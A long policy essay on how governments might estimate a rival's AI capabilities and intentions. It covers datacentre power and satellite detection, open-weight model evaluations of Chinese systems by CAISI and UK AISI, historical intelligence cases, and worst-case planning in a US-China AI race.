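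*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether a verifier can detect training from the pattern of a facility's power use over time. The method examines five-minute windows and wrongly flags about 1 percent of those without training. Some disguises make a run unlikely to be detected in any one window, but the evidence accumulates. A day has 288 windows, so a facility with no training would produce about three false alarms. If a disguised run triggered an alarm in 4 percent of windows, it would produce about 12, and the difference would soon be clear. The paper also finds that the most effective disguises slow training down or make it less efficient. However, the method requires detailed power readings, which a rival is unlikely to provide after it has closed other channels.

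Even complete power data would not reveal the quality of the resulting model, which depends on the training data, the algorithms and the skill of the staff. It also would not reveal safety practices, because a cluster gives off the same heat whether it is testing a model for dangerous behavior or training the next one.

Efficiency gains make a building's power capacity an even weaker guide to its computing power each year. Epoch projects that Google will add two more 79 MW buildings at Omaha in 2028, with about 304,000 and 401,000 H100-equivalents. The first building, which opened in 2024, has 40,000. An analyst who applied the first building's ratio of computing power to electricity to the last one would underestimate its computing power by a factor of about ten.

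Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that each year chips do twice as much work per watt and better algorithms halve the work required. A model that needs a 100 MW site this year would then need 25 MW next year and about 6 MW the year after. Frontier developers usually use such gains to train larger models, so their sites are likely to stay conspicuous. It is harder for an analyst to tell whether a rival has reached some fixed level, such as the ability to automate cyberattacks, because the site needed to reach it keeps getting smaller.

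### The chance of detecting a hidden project

Published estimates of how well governments could find an undeclared AI project differ mainly in what they assume about concealment and cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They rely on a single open study in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Cooling equipment explains the difference. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building, while a 1 MW site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels.

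Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. They acknowledge that this part of their analysis is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be a poor base for overtaking the leading developers, since it has less than 1 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by that measure in late 2026. But at 30 percent of its theoretical speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than the strictest proposed agreements would allow. The threshold will also rise as efficiency improves. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch projects for Omaha's last building, a 10 MW site would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

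A data center is hardest to hide during construction or repair. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a frontier-scale undersea site might escape detection completely once it was running, but that agencies would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance by satellite if they were watching for it. A government that starts looking only after a dialogue collapses may therefore have missed its best chance to find such a site.

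The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much more optimistic figure. Its *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, and describes how they might do it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. This assumes that they have made a deal, auditors can inspect the chip companies, and the companies hand over their customer records. A government acting alone against an uncooperative rival would have none of these advantages.

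Even 98.5 percent could leave many chips missing. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, more than Colossus 2 has, before accounting for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide, and the group expects a project with so small a share to progress slowly. Whether the missing chips are dangerous therefore depends on how much computing power the open projects have by then and how many of their algorithms leak.

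Research on nuclear proliferation offers a formal model of detection against concealment. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give each side a score. In 2025 the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret start at 20, and those that help others detect it start at 50. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

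The gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. Small changes in the gap make a large difference to the chance of detection when the two scores are nearly equal. The chance is about 98 percent when the detection score is 10 points ahead and about 12 percent when the concealment score is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10 percent, because a leak or a lucky find is always possible.

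The concealment score follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, because commercial technology improves continuously until it meets physical limits. The detection score rises in occasional steps, because governments tend to invest in detection after a crisis. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average and calculate the chance that at least one goes undetected within a decade:

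| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Two modest detection upgrades | Three large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

With a doubling time of seven months, even the large upgrades hardly help, because concealment soon far outpaces them. The results get worse if states notice this and become more willing to attempt a secret program. The attempt rate can then rise as much as fourfold, and the chance of at least one undetected program reaches 76 percent with modest upgrades and 59 percent with large ones.

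Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction. They chose the scores for plausibility, and they support the attempt rate partly with a count of secret programs that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. The numbers don't apply to AI, where a large data center has many legitimate uses and finding the building may not reveal its purpose. The difference in pace between concealment and detection seems relevant, since chips and algorithms improve every year for commercial reasons while governments upgrade their detection only occasionally. When concealment improves quickly in the model, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

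## Open publication and open-weight models as accidental transparency

American analysts can download the weights of most leading Chinese models and test how good they are, which photographs of a data center can't show. Chinese developers publish the weights largely to win users, and the House Homeland Security Committee also sees a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. With either motive, the help to foreign analysts is a side effect.

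### What a published model gives away

An evaluator who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't interfere. They can also keep the weights and run a test devised in 2028 on a model from 2026, even if the two governments have stopped talking by then.

The files also show the model's design, including its number of *parameters*, another word for weights. Many recent models send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, and the files show how many are active at a time. Developers often publish a paper as well, giving the amount of training text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. An analyst can then estimate the training compute with a standard approximation:

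Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of training. DeepSeek also reported that this stage took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 17 percent of its theoretical maximum, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, the chips would have needed to run at 170 percent of that maximum, so the claim would have been obviously false.

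The check is only partly independent. An outsider can count the parameters, but the company itself reports the token count and chip-hours, and could have understated both by the same factor.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

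Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for earlier American models with a similar θ. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The closest match to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

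CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released that June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It accessed the American models through their developers' interfaces, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both Chinese models on cyber skills alone, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI put the two models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025.

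Other estimates use indexes that combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between January and May 2026, and its earlier study compared Chinese with American models from 2023 to 2025. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

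| Evaluator | Model or group | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
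| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the cyber test The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It does not give a lag in months. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall cyber score for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

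### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The results DeepSeek chose to publish put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, not eight. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one public mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

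Private tests can err in the other direction and underrate a model. Evaluators who rent an open model from a hosting company may get a degraded version, so CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had published on the model's download page, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule used. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the closed model isn't significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the average lag from four months to six. Epoch also expresses the gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Because five months falls between the two lag estimates, a government considering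 a five-month slowdown in its AI work could use the same study to argue for or against it.

Models also arrive in jumps, a problem scaling01 describes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leading American model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in July. A Chinese model released in September scores 105. Its lag is eight months if measured from the January model, which it beats, or two months if measured from the July model, which still outscores it. A straight line between the American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of five months.

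Some published estimates give the gap in performance rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Scores bunch together as models approach 100 percent on an easy test, so a 3 percent gap may represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

Politics may play a part too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has its own agenda and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's showed a widening one. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The British institute, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's skill on short cyber tasks matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI had matched it to. The two institutes work closely together, but their agreement still makes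 it less likely that CAISI skewed its cyber results.

Together, these tests put the best open Chinese models of mid-2026 roughly four to eight months behind the best released American ones. The lag could be larger on unfamiliar or very long tasks. It may also be growing. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine months. Trump's figure of a year to a year and a half could be right only if American developers were holding back models far better than those they had released.

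### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek published V3's weights, along with the training figures given above, on December 26, 2024. R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, followed on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that AI developers would need far fewer chips. Trump called the release a "wake-up call".

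Most of the evidence had been public for at least a month. In May 2024, DeepSeek had published a paper on V3's predecessor describing much of the design that made V3 cheap, and in November it had put a preview of its reasoning model online. The V3 paper estimated the cost of the training run at $5.6 million.

Specialists had noticed V3, but investors and much of Washington were taken by surprise. Amodei wrote at the end of January that V3 was the release that should have attracted attention, that Anthropic had taken note of it at the time, and that it was in line with the usual fall in training costs. He was writing about a competitor after the event, but DeepSeek's paper supports him on the timing.

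Many of them had believed that export controls kept China far behind. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put the American lead at two to three years in May 2024. A free app that anyone could try changed many minds, which a technical paper published the day after Christmas was unlikely to do. Many people then overcorrected by reading the $5.6 million as the whole cost of DeepSeek's success. The company had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and it also excluded the purchase of the chips.

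No government body was publishing regular estimates of Chinese models at the time. CAISI released its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1. The two institutes took only a week with Kimi K3. The public reacted even faster, and K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the latest developments showed the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

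Open publication therefore prevents surprise only if someone reads the evidence and decision-makers believe that person. In January 2025, better access to DeepSeek would have made little difference, because the people who were surprised hadn't used the access they already had.

### What a release leaves out

A released model sets a lower limit on what its developer can do. For example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's table, the open model scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. The open model was roughly level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its open model would have badly underestimated the company.

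Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an interface. It scored 149, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 152, so the open models still gave a fair picture of what China had released at that point. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150, though Epoch doesn't record how customers could access it. ByteDance, which runs the Doubao chatbot, has also traditionally kept its leading models closed. More companies may close their models as they look for revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers had already begun to make money from the popularity of their open models.

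Developers also choose when to publish, and might time a release for just before a summit or a share sale. An analyst who saw a sudden jump in scores couldn't tell whether the company had just made the advance or had made it earlier and withheld it.

Some of a model's ability may also come from *distillation*, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. The ability is real even if the developer couldn't have reached that level unaided, and a hospital attacked with the copy would suffer just as much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results on the hardest cyber tasks, but tuning to public benchmarks or a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern. A better test would be whether the lag grows once American companies have blocked the copying, although tighter chip controls at the same time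 would make the cause harder to identify.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts, who can't download the leading American models, also know much less about how American developers built them. The earlier of the two Epoch AI studies lists training compute for many models and rates its confidence in each entry. It rates the entries for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "Confident" and the entry for GPT-5 "Speculative". It gives no compute figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

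Openness explains this difference better than nationality does. The entry for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is also "Confident", while the entry for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is "Speculative".

Beijing can still learn about American models from the test scores and long technical documents that American companies publish, and American government reports reveal more. CAISI published the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other American models, with some safeguards off, to show how far behind GLM-5.2 was. Chinese analysts can read those figures but can't repeat the tests. Those who distrust the US government must either accept its numbers or guess, whereas an American who doubts DeepSeek's claims can check them in a few days.

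### What silence can prove

Georgy Flerov's warning to Stalin about a secret Western bomb project shows what an analyst can learn when publication stops. In 1940 Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and their short report appeared in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for replies. He found none, and no new work on fission by the leading American and British physicists.

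Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with about a hundred papers in the year after its discovery. Flerov knew who the main researchers were and could see no scientific reason for all of them to drop the subject at once. He was right that the silence was deliberate. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers to keep them from Germany.

But Flerov could not tell from the silence in the journals how far the work had got. When he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, the Americans were still eight months from their first working reactor. Many physicists had also left nuclear research for radar, which could have explained part of the silence. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the bomb in 1941, so it is hard to know how much Flerov's letter contributed to the Soviet Union's decision to resume its own research that September.

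The same inference is weaker for an AI company, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance that a Chinese developer has joined a secret state project. Suppose also that a developer in such a project would stop publishing 80 percent of the time, and that any other developer would stop 30 percent of the time, because of commercial secrecy, a failed training run or a lack of chips. If the developer stops publishing, the chance that it has joined a secret project rises only to about 23 percent. If other developers stopped publishing only 5 percent of the time, which is closer to Flerov's situation, the chance would rise to 64 percent.

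OpenAI stopped describing its methods in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute. The company cited competition and safety. A Chinese analyst might have suspected a secret government program, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, but OpenAI was selling access to the model.

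If several rival Chinese companies stopped releasing both papers and products in the same month, that would be more suspicious, since companies with different commercial interests would be unlikely to make the same choice independently. Even then, Beijing might only have ordered them to stop giving their technology away. American analysts would be left with the last models they had downloaded. If those were six months behind the frontier and a year then passed without a release, the developers might have stalled and fallen 18 months behind, or caught up.

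## Planning against capabilities, planning against intentions, and the worst case

An American planner who can't tell whether China's developers have stalled or caught up still has to choose how fast to build. An old rule of military planning is to prepare for what a rival could do, whatever it seems to want. Taken strictly, the rule means preparing for things the rival may not want to do.

### The case for setting intentions aside

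The rule assumes that intentions are hidden, that they can change faster than a state can build forces in response, and that a mistake about them may be fatal.

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and the International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that intentions are hidden. By intentions he means a state's plans for threatening or using force. Only a handful of people know these plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them. Outsiders therefore look for indirect signs, none of which Rosato considers reliable. Even a state that wants only security may attack a rival to get it. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful, and the security institutions they join have seldom been able to punish them. Peaceful states may also act tough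 to deter attackers, so even hostile behavior is ambiguous.

Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to judge, because a new leader may take office or the current one may change their mind. Whether this matters depends on how much warning a state gets. Suppose a rival would need 18 months to build a dangerous system after deciding to, and the state would need 10 months to respond. The state can wait if it would notice the decision after six months, but if it would notice only after 12, it has to start responding before it knows what the rival wants. Losing visibility therefore strengthens the case for planning against capabilities, even if the rival hasn't changed. In AI the warning may be short, because a government that already has the chips can reassign them quickly and train a model within months.

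A state that underestimates its rival may lose a war, while one that overestimates it usually just wastes money, and the premise about fatal error depends on this difference. But a state that hurries its AI program because it has overestimated its rival may also skip safety tests, which could be fatal too. The premise therefore supports speeding up an AI program less strongly than it supported buying extra bombers.

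Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had both argued in earlier books that states can learn about each other from *costly signals*, which are actions that use up resources or limit a state's later choices. An aggressive state can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one, so the promise carries no information. Costly signals are more informative because an aggressive state is less willing to send them.

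Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and that a peaceful rival would admit foreign inspectors to its data centers 60 percent of the time and an aggressive one 20 percent. If the rival admits them, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is peaceful rises to 75 percent. That is well short of the confidence Rosato has in mind, but a planner who acts on probabilities can use it.

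Rosato's position is therefore strongest as a warning against certainty. In a 2021 book, Rosato went further, arguing that great powers mistrusted each other even when historians usually describe them as trusting, as with the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. If so, the two countries ended the Cold War despite their mistrust.

### Assumptions inside a capability estimate

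Analysts have to infer a rival's capabilities when they can't see them, just as they infer its intentions, so planning against capabilities is less factual than it sounds. The earlier estimate of a data center's training capacity began with clear satellite images and still gave a very wide range. Analysts would have to rely far more on judgment for a site that nobody had photographed.

The high end of that range also included a guess about intentions, because it assumed that the owner would do the most it could and assign every chip to a single training run. A forecast of a rival's forces several years ahead always involves such a guess, since the rival hasn't yet decided how much of its factories' capacity to use. American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles depended heavily on guesses of this kind.

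Planners who say they take no view of intentions have usually already made a judgment about them. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy many American cities, but Washington is confident that Britain won't attack, so it doesn't plan against them. It plans against Chinese and Russian submarines because it lacks that confidence. A planner who then assumes that China will use every capability to the full is assuming a hostile intention that no analyst has had to defend.

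In 1978, Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and former CIA analyst, listed ten common fallacies in estimating Soviet intentions. One was to assume the worst when in doubt. Another was the belief that Soviet forces were larger than deterrence required, which led some Americans to conclude that Moscow must want them for attack. But a frightened Soviet planner who assumed the worst about the United States would also have asked for more forces than deterrence required. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits Garthoff's list, notes that measures able to meet the worst case may fail or do serious harm against a lesser threat.

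A rival may not have a clear intention to discover. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) treats intentions as how a state expects to act in a wide range of future situations. These are usually not detailed plans, and a government may not know what it would do. Jervis also suggested that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile and more centrally coordinated than they really are, while assuming that their own peaceful aims are obvious. An American leader might, for example, see a single plan in the separate decisions of Chinese companies, ministries and city governments. A planner who leaves open the question of a rival's intentions is therefore likely to suspect that they are hostile.

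### How leaders and agencies judged their adversaries

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how governments have judged rivals' intentions in practice. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She sorted the judgments by whether observers thought the rival was determined to expand, would expand only if an easy opportunity arose, or was content with its position.

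Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival. The first was that they look at changes in its military strength, and the second was that they look at costly actions such as invasions and treaties. The third was that leaders and intelligence agencies look at different evidence, with leaders favoring vivid personal impressions and agencies favoring what they were practiced at measuring. In each of her three cases, she checked whether judgments changed when the evidence did, and whether people at the time gave that evidence as their reason. The third explanation fitted the cases best.

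Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers drew different conclusions from the same events. By early 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, believed that the Soviet Union was pursuing a "grand design" of expansion. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was taking opportunities as they came. In 1978 Brzezinski had sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out Soviet military forces, although their growth would have helped his case.

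Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which convinced him that its aims were expansionist. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter's reaction was partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they had reached an understanding. He took Brezhnev's explanation of the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance, who didn't feel the same betrayal, still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

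The intelligence agencies hardly mentioned such actions in their joint estimates. They inferred Soviet aims from the military balance. In a 1978 estimate, they expected assertive Soviet behavior to continue as long as Moscow saw its strength growing and the West's declining. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

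Yarhi-Milo's evidence counts against the idea that governments simply plan against capabilities, though she didn't ask whether these judgments were correct, and her observers all worked for Western democracies. The leaders relied mostly on behavior and personal contact, and the agencies used capabilities as evidence of intentions. If leaders stop meeting and dialogues end, the agencies' estimates may carry more weight. In AI, that could mean judging Beijing's aims largely by its chips and data centers.

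### Worst-case planning as a decision rule

*Minimax* is a standard version of worst-case planning in decision theory. The planner lists every version of the rival consistent with the evidence, without assigning probabilities to them. The planner then finds the largest loss that each of its own possible programs could suffer and picks the program for which that loss is smallest.

Suppose a state must choose between a careful program, which tests each model fully before building the next, and a fast one, which cuts testing. Its rival may be distant (more than a year behind), close (about six months behind) or level, with a hidden program as good as the state's own. Analysts put the chances at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The losses below are illustrative and combine harm from accidents with harm from being overtaken.

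| Program | Distant rival (60%) | Close rival (30%) | Level rival (10%) | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Fast, rival keeps its pace | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 32 |
| Fast, rival speeds up too | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 52 |

The expected loss is the average of the three losses, weighted by their chances. If the rival keeps its pace, a state that minimizes expected loss chooses the careful program, which has an expected loss of 18, compared with 32 for the fast one. A worst-case planner chooses the fast program because its worst loss is 50, compared with 90 for the careful one.

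The two methods differ in how much weight they give a 10 percent chance. If the distant rival stayed twice as likely as the close one, the fast program would have the lower expected loss only when the chance of a level rival exceeded one in three. A worst-case planner would choose the fast program even if that chance were one in a thousand.

Evidence almost never rules out a dangerous rival, so planners ignore the possible rivals they consider too unlikely. In this example, a planner who ignores those with less than a 5 percent chance builds fast, while one who ignores those with less than a 15 percent chance builds carefully. Choosing a cutoff is therefore a judgment about probability, even if the planner never states it.

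A cautious planner gives severe losses extra weight but, unlike a worst-case planner, still considers how likely they are. A cautious planner who tripled the weight of the level rival, from 10 to 30 percent, would still choose the careful program, by 34 to 36.

Threat inflation happens in the estimate, before anyone chooses a program. If analysts reported a 40 percent chance of a level rival when their evidence supported only 10, a leader who minimized expected loss would choose the fast program, with an expected loss of 38 rather than 42. Correcting the estimate would change that leader's choice but not a worst-case planner's, because under the worst-case rule the fast program is the better choice at either probability. Under the inflated estimate, both leaders would build fast, so an outside observer couldn't tell them apart by their choice of program.

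So far the rival has kept the same pace whatever the state does. In the last row of the table, the rival sees the fast program, speeds up and cuts its own testing. The state's lead shrinks, and either country could now cause an accident. The fast program's expected loss rises to 52 and its worst loss to 100, so even a worst-case planner now prefers the careful program, whose worst loss is 90. The planner who chose the fast program had considered how strong the rival might be but not how it might respond.

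This result would reverse if the rival would see a careful program as a chance to overtake and speed up, while a fast program would discourage it from trying. Suppose a careful program changed the chances of a distant, close and level rival to 30, 30 and 40 percent, and a fast program left the original chances in place. The expected loss would then be 43.5 for the careful program and 32 for the fast one. A state therefore has to judge how its rival would respond, which is a question about intentions. Researchers use two-player models of racing to study when each response makes sense.

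### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

American warnings about Chinese AI have often conflated capability and intention. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Outsiders can check resources and progress far more easily than plans.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the best-known call for a race to AGI. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the highest priority in American defense procurement. But Reuters, in Tong's *US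 government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that it gave no specific investment strategies.

The recommendation defines AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A state could reach the first standard years before the second. Having two definitions makes it harder to say whether China is pursuing AGI in the commission's sense, or when an American program would have achieved it.

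Much of USCC's evidence concerns capability and industrial ambition. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. State-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, by one estimate, and the government wanted to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The chapter also mentions Project 596, the national program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. AGI appears in the recommendation but not in the chapter's discussion of chips, computing power and Chinese policy. The 2017 plan's target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 looks more like a goal for industrial growth than a bid for superhuman machines.

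In the same chapter, the commission judged that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology. An American program could still make sense as worst-case planning, because the commission believed that whichever country led in such technologies would tip the balance of power. That argument doesn't require China to be racing, but Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". This is a claim about what Beijing has decided, so it needs separate evidence.

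Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides better evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society, but finds that the Chinese state has "by no means de-emphasized" its pursuit of AGI. It describes investment in several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns through a physical body such as a robot's. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* quotes Chinese scientists who present embodied AI as a route to AGI. Scientists everywhere describe their work in terms that attract funding, so these statements are weaker evidence of government policy than the funding itself.

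Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that Chinese companies are racing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in pursuit of AGI, and Brookings describes the Chinese approach as a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future. Chinese companies might choose differently if they had more chips. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC's own researchers, has since described a similar strategy. It argues that open models help China gather data from its factories, an advantage that depends less and less on having the best hardware.

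CSET and Brookings disagree less than they seem to when AI competition is treated as a single race, because a government can fund research toward AGI while giving most of its attention to factories. CNAS likewise found a mixture of aims. Racing is a response to what the other side is believed to be doing, so a government can also pursue AGI without racing. CSET's evidence supports the claim that a government is pursuing AGI but is of little help in judging whether it is racing.

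Official statements probably can't settle the matter. Scholars disagree about whether Beijing's statements show that its broader foreign policy aims are stable. In an exchange of letters by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), one critic replied that even if the aims haven't changed, China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown.

The allocation of chips would be more informative, because China is short of them and its companies can't use chips committed to a national AGI project to serve customers. If Beijing took computing power from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei and gave it to one closed laboratory, that would be strong evidence of a race. If the companies kept their chips and went on competing for customers, the case for a race would be weaker, though a smaller secret project could still exist. American analysts would find this evidence harder to get with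 less access to Chinese laboratories.

Chinese planners have to make the same judgment about the United States. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that Beijing would rationally see an American superintelligence project as an existential threat if the system promised a decisive military advantage. A careful analyst in Beijing would know that the commission can only advise Congress. But an analyst who planned against capabilities would also know that the United States has far more AI computing power than China, and that a program like the one the commission proposed is well within its means.

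## How the bomber gap and missile gap estimates were made

In the 1950s American analysts had to forecast how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build, and much of their evidence was about what its factories could produce. The US government has since declassified many of the forecasts, so anyone can compare them with how many the Soviet Union actually had.

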